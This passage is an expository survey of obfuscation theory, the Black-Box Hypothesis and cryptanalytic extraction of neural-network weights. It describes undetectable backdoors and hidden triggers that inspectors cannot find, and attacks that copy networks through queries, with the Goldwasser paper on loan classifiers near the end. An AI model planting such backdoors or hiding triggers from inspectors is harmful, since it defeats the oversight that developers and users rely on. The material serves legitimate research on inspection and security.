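No efficient querier can answer correctly with probability above 2/3 on every circuit in the set. Such a querier would also be right more than 2/3 of the time on a random draw from the family, but unlearnability limits that probability to negligibly more than 1/2. Knowing the circuit's size doesn't help, because the set also contains padded circuits, and padding can make all the source circuits for a given k the same size. So if one-way functions exist, the promise version of the hypothesis is false.

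Barak and colleagues think a weaker assumption than the existence of one-way functions might be enough to refute the conjecture. A refutation only has to show that every efficient querier fails on some circuit, whereas the family makes queriers fail on average. The promise version is already false if satisfiability has an efficient algorithm, so disproving it on the assumption that no such algorithm exists would disprove it unconditionally. That assumption is weaker than the existence of one-way functions, which requires hard problems that one can generate at random together with their solutions.

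### Why the promise is hard to drop

The Black-Box Hypothesis itself is about properties that every circuit either has or lacks. Refuting it with the same family would require extending the question to circuits outside the family, and the two obvious ways to do this don't work.

One is to answer "yes" for any circuit from which A leads to a secret that begins with 1. This is efficient, but the property may no longer be semantic. In the two-bit example with α = 10 and β = 01, one circuit for C made the extractor send a NOT query to Hom, and another did not. Suppose someone alters D so that it answers this one query with an encryption of 0 instead of 1. With the first circuit, the extractor then gets an encryption of 00, and B returns 00 instead of α, but with the second circuit it still obtains α. The extractor's result therefore depends on which circuit for C it reads, even though both compute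 the same function and come with the same altered D.

The other is to answer "yes" for circuits that are equivalent to a source circuit whose secret begins with 1, and "no" for all others. This property is semantic, but deciding it is at least as hard as satisfiability. Let φ be any circuit with k input bits. Draw a member of the family whose secret begins with 1, and change its first component, C_{α,β}, so that the first output bit flips at every input where φ returns 1. If φ never returns 1, the function hasn't changed and the answer is "yes". If φ returns 1 anywhere, the new function is not in the family, so the answer is "no". This is because its third component still returns the text of D, which contains α and β, and only the unaltered C_{α,β} matches those values. An efficient algorithm for this property would therefore decide whether φ is satisfiable.

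Barak and colleagues looked for a hint in how a promise affects Rice's theorem, with mixed results. If the promise is that every program stops, anyone can decide whether a program returns 1 on input 0 by running it, so the theorem fails in its original form. It still holds if "trivial" is redefined to mean that a querier who knows the program's length can decide the property. The querier lists all programs of that length, discards those that contradict the answers so far, and runs the decision procedure on the rest, making more queries until all the results agree. For circuits, the same method would take exponential time, because there are exponentially many circuits of a given size.

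The theorem fails again if the querier doesn't know the length of the code. Suppose every program is promised to halt, and either to return 0 on every input or to return 1 on some input smaller than the length of the shortest program for the same function. Someone who has the code can tell which by trying all inputs up to the code's length, since the code is at least as long as the shortest program. A querier who has seen only zeros never knows whether they have tried enough inputs.

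### What the promise costs an inspector

The extractor comes with a guarantee only for programs that compute a member of the family. An inspector who receives an unfamiliar program can still run it, but then has to decide whether to believe the result. (An inspector who doesn't know what family a neural network's function belongs to is in the same position.)

The inspector can easily run the first component on the recovered α and check that the output is non-zero. They can also run the third component on α and check that it returns a properly formed D containing the same α and β. If either check fails, the program isn't in the family, unless it is one of the rare members in which β is all zeros. If both pass, the inspector knows how the program behaves at α, but not at other inputs.

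To trust the rebuilt source as a description of the whole program, the inspector needs to know that both give the same output on every input. The inspector can combine the two into a circuit that returns 1 wherever their outputs differ. They match exactly when this circuit is unsatisfiable, so in general the check is as hard as satisfiability.

Finding one input where the outputs differ proves that the program isn't in the family, because A never makes a mistake on a member. If a million random tests find no difference, the inspector can conclude only, with 95 percent confidence, that the outputs differ on fewer than about three inputs in a million. Random tests will almost certainly miss a difference that occurs on just one 128-bit input.

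Someone could exploit this by taking a member of the family and adding a backdoor that changes the output at one secret input. Unless the extractor queries that input, it recovers the correct α and γ but rebuilds the source without the backdoor, so the inspector gets a wrong description of the program.

This problem is also hard in the general case, but a satisfiability solver may be able to prove that a particular pair of circuits is equivalent. The seller can also help by disclosing the obfuscator they used and its coin tosses. The inspector then obfuscates the rebuilt source the same way and checks that the result is identical to the program they received.

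### Counterexamples that would speed up satisfiability

An efficient algorithm for satisfiability would refute the Black-Box Hypothesis. Impagliazzo and colleagues conjecture the converse, that satisfiability is easy if the hypothesis is false. They call this conjecture informal and use "easy" to include algorithms that are only somewhat efficient. They prove versions of it for several kinds of counterexample to the hypothesis.

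Their main theorem uses a measure called sensitivity. A property here is a question about a function's table of outputs, with one output bit per row. A row is sensitive if changing its bit changes the answer. For the question "does the function ever return 1?", every row of the all-zeros table is sensitive, but a table with two 1s has no sensitive rows. To notice a change in a sensitive row, a querier has to look at that row with probability at least 2/3, so a table with s sensitive rows takes at least 2s/3 queries on average.

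The theorem concerns properties that an efficient algorithm can decide from circuits. Suppose that for almost every input length n, there is a function with exponentially many sensitive rows, say 2^(n/2), that also has a circuit of subexponential size. (Subexponential means 2 to a power that grows more slowly than n, such as 2^√n.) Then satisfiability can be solved by circuits of subexponential size. The proof tests a circuit φ as follows:

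1. A randomised method by Valiant and Vazirani turns φ into a short list of circuits. If φ is unsatisfiable, all of them are. If φ is satisfiable, then with probability at least 1/2 the list includes a circuit that returns 1 at exactly one input.
2. For each circuit on the list, XOR its input with a random string, which moves that one input to a random place.
3. XOR the circuit's output with the output of the circuit for the sensitive function f. If the listed circuit returns 1 at exactly one input, this changes one row of f's table. If φ is unsatisfiable, it changes nothing.
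4. Run the algorithm for the property on f and on the new circuit. If the answers differ, φ is satisfiable.

The test never calls an unsatisfiable circuit satisfiable, but it can miss a satisfiable one. With n = 100 and 2^50 sensitive rows, the guaranteed probability that one attempt succeeds is only about 2^−51. Impagliazzo and colleagues use a technique by Paturi and Pudlák to raise this probability while keeping the circuits subexponential. The test also needs a circuit for f, which exists for each input length but may be hard to find. The theorem therefore proves that small circuits for satisfiability exist, but doesn't show how to construct them.

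Such circuits would contradict a strong form of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which states that a restricted version of satisfiability takes at least 2^(αn) steps for some α > 0. According to *A Casual Tour Around a Circuit Complexity Bound* (2011), most researchers believe the ordinary form. If the stronger form is also true, the Black-Box Hypothesis does not fail in this way.

For some kinds of property, Impagliazzo and colleagues need weaker conditions or obtain a stronger conclusion:

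| Property that would refute the hypothesis | What would follow for satisfiability |
|---|---|
| Symmetric: depends only on how many inputs give 1 | Polynomial-size circuits |
| Monotone: changing outputs from 0 to 1 never turns "yes" into "no" | Subexponential circuits, even if the number of sensitive rows is only slightly more than polynomial and f has a much smaller circuit |
| Holds only for functions with circuits of subexponential size | Subexponential circuits |

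The symmetric case is the easiest to follow. If the answer changes between k − 1 and k ones, then at least half of the rows are sensitive in either all tables with k − 1 ones or all tables with k ones. A function that returns 1 on only the first k − 1 or k inputs, whichever count applies, has such a table, and a small circuit can compute it by comparing its input with a fixed number.

The secret of the unobfuscatable family is hard to find by queries for a different reason: the querier doesn't know α. Changing the first bit of γ changes the function only at α, so only one row is sensitive within the family. The main theorem would apply to an extension of this promise problem to all circuits only if the extended property had many sensitive rows for some function with a small circuit.

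Impagliazzo and colleagues settle whether the hypothesis holds for some restricted kinds of program. A read-once branching program is a flowchart that tests each input bit at most once on any path. Someone with the code can tell whether the program ever returns 1 by checking whether a path leads from the start to a 1, but a querier needs exponentially many queries. The hypothesis is therefore false for these programs, without any assumption. It is true for monotone read-once formulas, which consist of AND and OR gates and use each input bit only once. A querier can learn such a formula exactly with roughly n² queries, so having the code gives no further information about the function.

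*The Quantum Strong Exponential-Time Hypothesis* (2019) makes a related but sharper conjecture about quantum computers. It concerns properties that stay just as hard to decide by queries when the functions have short descriptions. The conjecture is that deciding such a property from the description takes a quantum computer at least about as many steps as it would need queries. For satisfiability, it would need about 2^(n/2) queries.

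### Weaker inspectors and stronger programs

Chapman and Williams vary both the programs and the algorithms that analyse them. They can prove the hypothesis when the analysing algorithm is weak enough, for example when it is a constant-depth circuit whose AND and OR gates can each read any number of wires. Such circuits can't compute parity (whether a string has an odd number of 1s) unless they are very large.

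Suppose such an analyst could decide a semantic property that some circuit C has and the circuit that always returns 0 lacks. For any string y, consider the circuit

D_y(x) = C(x) AND parity(y),

with y written into it. If y has an odd number of 1s, D_y computes the same function as C, and otherwise it always returns 0. The analyst's answer about D_y would therefore reveal the parity of y. Writing the description of D_y takes almost no work, because each of its bits depends on at most one bit of y. So the analyst would amount to a small constant-depth circuit for parity, which is impossible. As in the proof of Rice's theorem, the new program behaves like C or like a trivial program depending on the answer to a hard question.

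So these analysts can't decide any non-trivial semantic property of circuits with a given number of inputs, even whether a circuit returns 0 on the all-zeros input. They are too weak to run the circuits they read. The result therefore has little bearing on an inspector who can run the program, the case the original hypothesis covers.

Chapman and Williams also prove an equivalence for nondeterministic circuits, which are more powerful. A nondeterministic circuit has extra input bits for guesses and accepts an input if some guess makes it return 1. If the analysts are polynomial-size circuits, the hypothesis holds for nondeterministic circuits exactly when no polynomial-size circuits solve satisfiability. Chapman and Williams derive a similar equivalence for symmetric properties of ordinary circuits from the work of Impagliazzo and colleagues. In both cases, the hypothesis is false exactly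 when satisfiability is easy, and the 2017 conjecture is that the same is true in general. In 2021, Chapman and Williams still described the hypothesis for ordinary circuits and arbitrary semantic properties as a major open problem.

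## From circuits to neural networks, premise by premise

A neural network is also a program. It passes its input through layers of neurons. Each neuron multiplies its inputs by adjustable numbers, the weights, adds up the results and applies a simple function, the activation, to the total. If a network computed a member of an unobfuscatable family, an inspector with the weights could learn something that no efficient test of the network's behaviour would reveal. To conclude that inspectors of real networks have this advantage, one needs six premises:

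1. Networks can compute members of an unobfuscatable family.
2. Queries aren't enough to copy the network.
3. The inspector knows which family the network belongs to.
4. The network computes its function exactly, or accurately enough for a robust family.
5. Training produces such functions.
6. What the inspector wants to know is a secret of this kind.

The first four premises are about whether such networks can exist. The other two connect these networks to the ones companies train and to the questions inspectors ask.

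### From gates to neurons

The gates in Barak and colleagues' main construction take one or two bits each. A threshold gate can take any number of bits. It multiplies each bit by a fixed weight, adds the products, and returns 1 if the sum reaches a fixed threshold and 0 otherwise. This is a neuron with a step activation. If all the weights are 1, a threshold of n gives the AND of n bits and a threshold of 1 gives their OR. A single input with weight −1 and threshold 0 gives NOT.

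Barak and colleagues prove that if factoring Blum integers is hard, there is an unobfuscatable family consisting of threshold circuits with constant depth and polynomial size. (A Blum integer is the product of two primes that each leave a remainder of 3 when divided by 4.) Constant depth means the number of layers stays the same as k grows and only their width increases. The same result follows from the Decisional Diffie–Hellman assumption, which is that someone who sees g^a and g^b can't efficiently tell g^(ab) from a random power of g.

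The proof goes through the original construction part by part. The two components that return zeros everywhere except at α mainly have to compare their input with α, which takes one threshold gate. D mostly evaluates pseudorandom functions, which it uses to encrypt, to decrypt and to replace coin tosses. Naor and Reingold had already designed pseudorandom functions that constant-depth threshold circuits can compute, so such circuits can compute D too. D can be this shallow because it performs only one gate operation per query. The extractor works through the scrambled circuit, which may have thousands of layers, one query at a time.

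Modern networks rarely use the step activation, because training relies on small changes in the weights producing small changes in the output. A common alternative is ReLU, which returns its input if that is positive and 0 otherwise. Two ReLU neurons can do the work of a threshold gate with integer weights. If s is the weighted sum and t the threshold, then

ReLU(s − t + 1) − ReLU(s − t)

is 1 when s is at least t, and 0 when s is at most t − 1. A ReLU network with a fixed number of layers can therefore compute any member of the family on bit strings. If the number of layers may grow with k, the existence of one-way functions is enough, because a network can imitate any circuit gate by gate. For example, ReLU(x + y − 1) is the AND of two bits.

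The extractor works on circuits of two-input gates, not on weights. But computers do arithmetic with logic gates, so any network that runs at finite precision is a circuit, with perhaps 2,000 gates for each multiplication and addition. A network with a million weights, each used once per input, then has two billion gates, and the extractor runs the network about once per gate. That comes to 2 × 10^15 multiplications, or 20 seconds on a processor that performs 10^14 per second. Since the time grows with the square of the network's size, a billion weights would take the same processor about 230 days, and a trillion about 630,000 years. The extractor is efficient by the cryptographic definition but could be very slow in practice.

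### Copying a network with queries

If a querier can copy a network exactly, the weights give the inspector no advantage, because the querier can run the extractor on the copy. Cryptographers can already copy small networks. Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov (2020), in *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models*, treat the weights as the key of a cipher and recover them by querying the network on chosen inputs. They argue that networks should be vulnerable because nobody designs them to resist such attacks, and cryptographers took decades to design ciphers that do.

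The attack uses the fact that a ReLU network is piecewise linear. Consider a network with a single neuron,

f(x1, x2) = 5 × ReLU(2x1 − 3x2 + 1).

The output has a kink wherever the sum inside the ReLU is zero, for example at (1, 1). The attacker takes a small step ε forwards and backwards from this point, adds the two outputs, and subtracts twice the output at the point itself. Stepping in x1 gives 10ε and stepping in x2 gives 15ε, so the magnitudes of the weights are in the ratio 2 to 3. Stepping in both at once gives 5ε, which is the difference between the first two results rather than their sum, so the weights have opposite signs.

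In a larger network, the other neurons are normally not at their own kinks, so their contributions change linearly and cancel out of the calculation. This leaves the weights of one neuron, up to a common factor. The size of this factor doesn't matter, because the next layer's weights can compensate for it, but the attacker needs a separate test to find its sign. Once they know the whole first layer, they can calculate its outputs and attack the second layer in the same way.

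Carlini and colleagues used about 3 million queries to recover a network with about 100,000 parameters, trained to recognise handwritten digits, in under an hour. The copy's output was within about 3 × 10^−8 of the original's on every input. They assumed that the attacker knows the architecture, may submit any real numbers, and sees the network's complete numerical output, computed with 64-bit arithmetic.

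*Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Networks Without Known Architecture Assumption* (Shen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) removes the first of these assumptions. The attacker guesses that a layer has one neuron, then two, and so on, and runs part of the extraction for each guess. If the guess is too high, the weight vectors recovered for the next layer end in zeros, one for each extra neuron. For example, if the layer has 20 neurons and the attacker guesses 23, each vector ends in three zeros.

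This attack recovered the architecture and weights of every network that Shen and colleagues report testing. The smallest had 10 inputs, two hidden layers of 20 neurons and one output. The largest had 784 inputs, two hidden layers of 64 neurons and ten outputs, with about 55,000 parameters in total. Each run took between about 280,000 and 14 million queries, and the slowest lasted two and a half hours. In some runs, including the only one on the smallest network, the researchers supplied the correct signs of the neurons instead of recovering them. The attacker still sees the raw numerical outputs.

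Other work relaxes different conditions. The 2020 attack requires piecewise linear activations. *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Deep Neural Networks with Non-Linear Activations* (Asselineau, Derbez and colleagues, 2026) extends extraction to activations such as GELU, a smooth relative of ReLU. *End-to-End Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Using Efficient Sign Recovery* (2026) deals with attackers who see only the network's final classification. It reports that its copies of networks with four and six hidden layers, each with 16 neurons, agree with the originals on over 98 percent of 100,000 random inputs.

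These networks are tiny compared with language models, which can have billions of weights. *ML Models Are Not Ciphers* (2026) notes that the efficient query attacks rely on high precision and relatively small or simple networks, and don't apply to the larger image networks it studies, which use 16-bit arithmetic. But the lack of a practical attack on large networks doesn't prove that queries can't copy them.

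A nearly perfect copy may also lack the secret. The attack on final classifications recovers all neurons except "dead and almost-dead" ones, which never or hardly ever switch on. A neuron that responds to a single 128-bit string is almost dead. Leaving it out hardly affects agreement on random inputs, but it makes the copy useless to an inspector looking for that string.

Copying also has a theoretical limit. Assuming either Decisional Diffie–Hellman or the hardness of Learning With Errors, Chen, Gollakota and colleagues (2022) prove in *Hardness of Noise-Free Learning for Two-Hidden-Layer Neural Networks* that no efficient algorithm can learn all ReLU networks of a certain constant depth from queries, even approximately and even if it may query any real-valued point. They cite an efficient algorithm that does learn every network with one hidden layer from queries. So whether queries are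 enough depends on the network, and no efficient attack will work on every network unless both assumptions are false. The theorem is about learning and does not provide an extractor.

### Queries that aren't bit strings

The proofs that queries can't reveal the secret of an unobfuscatable family assume that the querier submits bit strings. A ReLU network also accepts fractions, negative numbers and very large numbers, and its outputs on those inputs can reveal more.

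Shamir, Gerault and colleagues, in *Deep Neural Cryptography*, demonstrate this with a point function. If its special input is 101, a single neuron is enough:

ReLU(x1 − x2 + x3 − 1).

Someone restricted to bit strings has to guess the special string, which takes about 2^n queries for n bits. With real-number inputs, they need only n queries, one for each bit. Each query adds n to one input and leaves the others at 0.5. In the example, (3.5, 0.5, 0.5) gives 2.5, so the first bit is 1. The second bit is 0 because (0.5, 3.5, 0.5) gives 0, and the third is 1 because (0.5, 0.5, 3.5) gives 2.5.

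The same method would defeat a direct translation of the unobfuscatable family, because the obvious ReLU version of C_{α,β} contains such a neuron for α. With k = 128, a querier who can send real numbers would find α in 128 queries. They could then submit α to the third component and receive the secret, γ.

Ciphers have the same problem. Gerault, Hambitzer and colleagues (2026) write AES as a ReLU network that is correct on all bit strings, then use real-valued inputs to recover its 128-bit key with 100 percent success. Kim (2026), in *Assessing Geometric Security of AES Neural Realizations*, also finds a fundamental gap between a cipher's security on bits and the security of a network that computes it.

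To remedy this, Gerault and colleagues add layers that turn every input below about a third into 0 and every input above about two thirds into 1. Inputs in between would become fractions, so another part of the network forces all outputs to zero if any input lies in that range. Every real-valued query then returns either zeros or an answer that the querier could have worked out from a single bit-string query. This adds only a constant number of layers and a number of neurons proportional to the number of inputs and outputs. In their proof, Chen and colleagues similarly subtract a large number from the output whenever an input is too close to the boundary between 0 and 1.

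The remedy is provably secure if the network computes with exact real numbers, but computers round them. Kim and Lee (2026), in *Cryptanalysis of Deep Neural Cryptography*, found an input value that the protective layers fail to turn into a bit, and used it to recover the key of the protected AES-128 network in 128 queries. The attack works in all four number formats they tested, from 16 to 64 bits.

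Such a failure can arise in the rounding layer itself. The layer computes 3 × (ReLU(x − 0.33) − ReLU(x − 0.66)), which should be about 1 for any large x. But in one common 16-bit format, numbers between 256 and 512 are a quarter apart. For x = 300, the two differences round to 299.75 and 299.25, and the result is 1.5. Kim and Lee block their attack by first forcing every input into the range from 0 to 1. They leave open whether the whole construction can be proved secure at finite precision.

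A designer can avoid the problem by putting an ordinary program in front of the network to reject any input other than 0 or 1. Queriers can then submit only bit strings, so the original proof applies. Some services already impose a similar restriction. Users of a language model typically send text, which the service converts into numbers from a fixed list, so they can't submit a value halfway between two words. A service that accepts arbitrary numbers would need another defence.

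The extractor submits only bit strings, so it works on any network that computes the right function on them, whatever the network does with other inputs. The querier's chances do depend on what the network does with other inputs, so two networks that compute the same function on bit strings can differ in whether their weights give an inspector an advantage.

### Knowing what to look for

The extractor is designed for one particular family. It depends on which input bits are the selector, how D represents ciphertexts and operations, and which component returns the secret. Suppose a developer takes a member of the family and flips its input bits wherever a hidden string s has a 1. The new function is just as hard to learn from bit-string queries, and anyone who knows s can undo the change and run the extractor. An inspector who doesn't know s would query the wrong inputs, and the theorem no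 longer guarantees that they can recover anything.

An inspector could try the extractors for a thousand known families, but they couldn't rule out a secret belonging to a family they hadn't thought of.

The developer could tell the inspector which family it is, but a developer that cooperative could also hand over the secret. Knowing the family is therefore most useful when the developer is willing to name it but the inspector doesn't trust what the developer says about the secret. For the claim that suitable networks exist, it is enough that making the family public doesn't help the querier. It doesn't, because unlearnability holds even against queriers who know the whole construction except the random choices.

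### Exact networks and approximate ones

A network built from small whole-number weights can be exact on bit strings. A standard 16-bit format represents every integer up to 2,048 exactly, and a 32-bit format every integer up to about 16.8 million. The neuron that recognises a 128-bit α adds at most 128 ones, so rounding doesn't affect it.

Developers often train a finished network further or store its weights with fewer bits to save memory, and either can change its outputs. Robust families tolerate many changed outputs, as long as the altered network still agrees with the original on more than half of uniformly random inputs.

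A developer who compresses an image network usually checks only that it still recognises a set of test pictures, say 10,000 of them. But an image of 784 pixels with 256 shades of grey can take about 10^1888 forms, almost all of which look like noise. The compressed network could agree with the original on every test picture and disagree on nearly all other inputs, so the test doesn't show that a secret of this kind has survived.

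The exactness requirement has little meaning for a network that nobody derived from a member of a family. Every network computes its own function exactly and makes errors only relative to some target. The question is then whether the network's own function belongs to an unobfuscatable family, which depends on how training works.

### Networks on which weights win

The first four premises are enough to prove that networks exist in which an inspector with the weights can learn a secret that no efficient tester can learn from queries. To build one, a designer draws a member of the constant-depth family, translates its gates into ReLU neurons with whole-number weights, and adds a program that accepts only bits. An inspector who knows the family can compute the secret γ from the weights, but if factoring Blum integers is hard, no efficient tester can tell γ from a random string.

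The inspector can do this even if the developer first reorders neurons, splits one neuron into several, adds layers or switches to a different architecture, as long as the network still gives the same outputs on bit strings and stays manageable in size.

An inspector often needs less than this. If the developer hands over the network as it is, the secret only has to be readable from those particular weights. The neuron for the string 101 had weights of +1, −1 and +1, so anyone can read the string from them. With 128 bits, a tester who can send only bit strings has almost no chance of finding the string, but the inspector can still read it from the signs of the weights. This example shows that weights can reveal more than queries, even without a theorem about unobfuscatable families. The theorem adds that for some functions, the developer can't prevent this by scrambling the network.

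### Does training lead there?

A designer can set a network's weights by hand, but companies obtain theirs by training, which adjusts the weights step by step until the network fits a set of examples. Training on input-output pairs uses only information that a querier could obtain, and a querier usually has more freedom to choose the inputs. Since no efficient querier can write a program for a randomly drawn member of an unobfuscatable family, no efficient training method can learn that member exactly from examples of its behaviour alone.

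Experience with ciphers supports the same conclusion. Shamir and colleagues report that researchers have repeatedly tried to train networks on pairs of AES inputs and outputs and have always failed, because the networks can memorise the examples but don't produce correct outputs for new inputs. Shamir and colleagues instead construct a network that computes AES from the cipher's operations. One of the cipher's small lookup tables, which maps eight bits to eight bits, takes 1,024 neurons in this construction.

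Random examples are not enough to learn even some very shallow networks efficiently. *From Local Pseudorandom Generators to Hardness of Learning* (2021) shows that, under an assumption about simple pseudorandom generators, no efficient algorithm learns every three-layer network with a modest number of hidden neurons, even when the inputs follow a standard normal distribution. Chen and colleagues prove a similar result for networks with two hidden layers under a different assumption.

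They also prove, without any assumption, a limit on learners that use only averages over many examples, with some error in each average. Noisy versions of gradient descent, the standard training method, are of this type. To learn networks with two hidden layers, such a learner needs either more than polynomially many averages or impractically precise ones.

These theorems are all about matching a target that someone else has chosen. Training could also end at a function with a secret that nobody chose. Networks start from random weights, and Carlini and colleagues cite work showing that networks with random weights become exponentially harder to learn as they get deeper, at least for learners that rely on averages. So a function can be hard to learn even if nobody designed it to be.

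But an unobfuscatable family also needs an extractor, and Barak and colleagues' extractor works only because the designer included D. None of the learning or extraction results discussed here includes a network that acquired anything comparable to D through ordinary training.

Training plausibly makes such secrets unlikely in the part of the function that the training examples determine. If gradient descent found that part from examples, a querier could find it too by training a second network on the first one's answers. Carlini and colleagues distinguish copies that perform the same task well from copies that reproduce the original's predictions, including its mistakes. Training a second network may produce only the first kind, because it starts from different random weights and the querier may not have the original data. On rare inputs the two networks can behave quite differently, and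 a secret could lie there.

We therefore have reason to doubt that training produces members of an unobfuscatable family, but no proof that it can't. A person who constructs a component, such as a hidden backdoor, and inserts it into a trained network doesn't need training to create it.

### Triggers and objectives

In an unobfuscatable family, the function determines the secret, an efficient querier can't find it, and an efficient algorithm can compute it from any implementation. Inspectors may want to know things that lack one or more of these properties.

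A hidden trigger is an input that makes a network behave unusually, such as by approving a payment it would otherwise refuse. The function a network computes determines its triggers, so any two networks that compute the same function have the same triggers. If the trigger is a random 128-bit string and similar strings don't cause the behavior, someone who can only query the network has almost no chance of finding it. So a trigger can have the first two properties.

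It need not have the third, because the developer can store the result of applying a one-way function to the trigger instead of the trigger itself, as a login system does with passwords. This wouldn't hide a trigger that was the α of an unobfuscatable family if the same network also included that family's D, but whoever plants a trigger has no reason to include D.

An inspector may only want to know whether a trigger exists, not what it is. This is also a property of the function, but deciding it in general is the satisfiability problem, which is thought to be hard even with the code. The weights of a particular network may be enough to decide it, but the existence of unobfuscatable families doesn't imply that they will be.

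Objectives are harder to classify because the word "objective" has more than one meaning. Suppose a network's objective is the pattern in what it would do in every possible situation, including those no tester can stage. Then the function determines the objective, but testers may be unable to discover it. The objective would still count as a secret of this kind only if there were an extractor for it, and nobody could specify an extractor without first stating precisely which patterns in a function's outputs count as which objectives.

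Suppose instead that an objective is something inside the network, such as a stored goal that it uses to choose its outputs. Then two networks could compute the same function but have different objectives, so the objective, like a comment in idle gates, couldn't be a secret of this kind. The weights of an individual network could still reveal its objective. The objective could also still matter, because further training acts on the weights and may change two networks differently even if their outputs were identical before. The theory of unobfuscatable families doesn't cover these differences, because it treats all implementations of a function alike.

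### Computing on weights and interpreting them

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to explain a network's behaviour by finding out what its neurons and connections represent. They might identify a neuron that responds to a particular word, or a group of neurons that together perform addition. They call such groups circuits too, in a looser sense than the one used for lists of gates. The result about unobfuscatable families does not necessarily support this work, although both concern what one can learn from the inside of a program.

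The construction doesn't support that inference, although Barak and colleagues don't discuss the question. Their extractor computes on the weights as data, without identifying what any neuron represents. It would still work if a developer scrambled the network until no neuron had a recognisable role, but a researcher looking for meaningful neurons might then find none.

The proof therefore shows that having the weights can be valuable, but it doesn't show whether interpreting them is a good way to use them. In the neuron with weights +1, −1 and +1, interpretation is easy, and an inspector can read the string 101 without D or an extractor. Whether the neurons of a trained network are as easy to read is an empirical question, and the answer may depend on whether the developer has tried to disguise the network.

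## Cryptographic secrets that weights do or do not reveal

The secret in an unobfuscatable family is a random string that protects nothing, but Barak and colleagues extend the idea to cryptographic keys. They convert a secure signature scheme, encryption scheme or pseudorandom function into one that is just as secure against queries, but anyone with an implementation can recover its key. Other cryptographers have proved the opposite kind of result for some neural networks, where even an inspector with all the weights can't tell whether there is a backdoor.

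### A signature scheme that gives away its key

A digital signature scheme has a signing key SK, which its owner keeps secret, and a verification key, which anyone may have. It is secure if nobody without SK can efficiently forge a signature on a new message, even after obtaining signatures on many messages of their choice. Barak and colleagues start with any secure scheme whose signing algorithm S tosses no coins. They draw a circuit C from an unobfuscatable family and sign a message m with

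S′(m) = (S(m), C(m), SK XOR π(C)),

where π(C) is the circuit's secret, a string as long as SK. The verifier checks S(m) and ignores the other two parts.

Suppose SK is 1011 and π(C) is 0110, so the third part of every signature is 1101. On its own, this string is compatible with all 16 possible keys, because each key corresponds to a different π(C). To narrow them down, a forger would have to learn something about π(C), which looks random to anyone who can only query C.

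The security proof replaces π(C) with a random string. If this made a forger noticeably less successful, someone could use the forger to tell π(C) from a random string. They would generate their own signing key, answer the forger's requests using that key and queries to C, and use the string they were given to form the third part. A successful forgery would then suggest that the string was π(C). Unlearnability rules out telling the two apart this way, so the forger must do almost as well with the random string. With that string, the third part is random and unrelated to SK, and C never depended on SK. An attacker on the original scheme could therefore produce both extra parts without help and use the forger to break that scheme, which is secure by assumption.

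Someone with any implementation of S′ can recover SK as follows:

1. They discard the first and third parts of the output, which leaves a circuit that computes C.
2. They run the extractor on this circuit to obtain π(C).
3. They sign any message and XOR the third part with π(C). In the example, 1101 XOR 0110 gives 1011.

This may seem a small loss for signing, since anyone with a signing program can already sign whatever they like. It is a greater loss for encryption, because an encryption program is not supposed to help anyone decrypt.

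### Encryption

Diffie and Hellman proposed using a "one-way compiler" to turn a private-key encryption scheme, in which the same key encrypts and decrypts, into a public-key one. Barak and colleagues prove that if secure private-key encryption exists, this fails for some secure schemes because every implementation of the encryption program reveals the key.

The signature construction doesn't carry over directly to encryption, because if a ciphertext contained C(m), an eavesdropper would notice when two ciphertexts encrypted the same message. Barak and colleagues therefore use a version of the family's circuit that tosses fresh coins whenever it encrypts a bit. A ciphertext consists of an ordinary encryption of m, this circuit's output on m, and SK XOR γ, where γ is the circuit's secret. They argue that the circuit's output hides m on all but a negligible fraction of inputs, which depend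 on the secret key. Someone with the program can toss the coins themselves and write the results into the code, producing an ordinary circuit from which they can extract γ and then SK.

Barak and colleagues require an implementation of a coin-tossing encryption program to produce ciphertexts with the same probabilities as the original. If users could choose the coin tosses as an input, the theorem would be trivial. A scheme could attach r XOR SK to each ciphertext, where r is a string of coin tosses and SK is the secret key, and anyone could read SK by setting r to zeros. Someone who could only query the program could do the same, so the example would not show that code reveals more than queries do.

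### A pseudorandom function with no safe implementation

The signature construction doesn't work for pseudorandom functions either. Its third part is the same for every input, and C returns zeros almost everywhere, so a querier would immediately see that the outputs weren't random. Barak and colleagues instead change the unobfuscatable family itself. Wherever one of its functions returned zeros, the new one returns the values of a pseudorandom function:

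- The first component returns β on input α and pseudorandom values elsewhere.
- Within D, the function B returns α when its ciphertexts decrypt to β, and pseudorandom values otherwise.
- The third component returns the source of D and γ on input α, and pseudorandom values elsewhere.

The other two functions in D return ciphertexts, which already look random. A querier therefore sees only random-looking strings unless they find α or a set of ciphertexts that decrypts to β, which they almost certainly won't.

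The extractor never used the zeros, so it works as before. It can recover the complete key only if the third component's answer also includes the keys of the functions that replaced the zeros.

The resulting function meets the standard definition of a pseudorandom function, yet no implementation of it can keep the key secret. This affects the Fiat–Shamir method for building signature schemes, in which the signer gets a "random" challenge from a public function. The method is secure if the function is truly random and everyone can only query it. Barak and colleagues describe a contrived pseudorandom function whose key lets its holder forge a signature. They then make the function unobfuscatable, so any public program for it reveals the key. A designer who tested the function only by querying it would not detect the flaw.

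### Backdoors that inspection cannot detect

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) considers a bank that hires an outside company to train a classifier for loan applications. A dishonest company might deliver a network with a backdoor, which lets anyone with a secret key turn a rejection into an approval by changing a few details of an application. The backdoor is undetectable if no efficient inspector can distinguish backdoored networks from honestly trained ones. The paper proves several theorems, which differ in what the inspector is given to examine.

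The first construction works with any training procedure and assumes only that one-way functions exist. An inspector with only query access can't find an input on which the backdoored network and the original differ. The backdoor is also non-replicable: someone who sees many altered inputs still can't produce a new one. Goldwasser and colleagues don't try to hide this backdoor from an inspector who has the weights. That inspector may well see that the network contains something suspicious, but still can't efficiently find an input that activates the backdoor.

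In the second theorem, the inspector has the architecture, the weights, the training data and the random numbers that the company says it used. The theorem covers networks with one hidden layer of cosine activations, trained by Random Fourier Features, a method that chooses the hidden layer's weights at random and trains only the output layer. It assumes that certain problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions, are hard in the worst case. Much of the cryptography meant to resist quantum computers rests on the same assumption. If it holds, no efficient inspector can tell a backdoored network from an honestly trained one more than negligibly better than chance. However, this backdoor is replicable, meaning that anyone who sees a single altered input can learn to alter others.

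Goldwasser and colleagues prove a similar result for ReLU networks with one random hidden layer, assuming that it is hard to detect a faint pattern involving only a few coordinates of high-dimensional data. They leave open whether such backdoors can survive training every layer, as companies usually do. They call the theorem for cosine networks a proof of concept.

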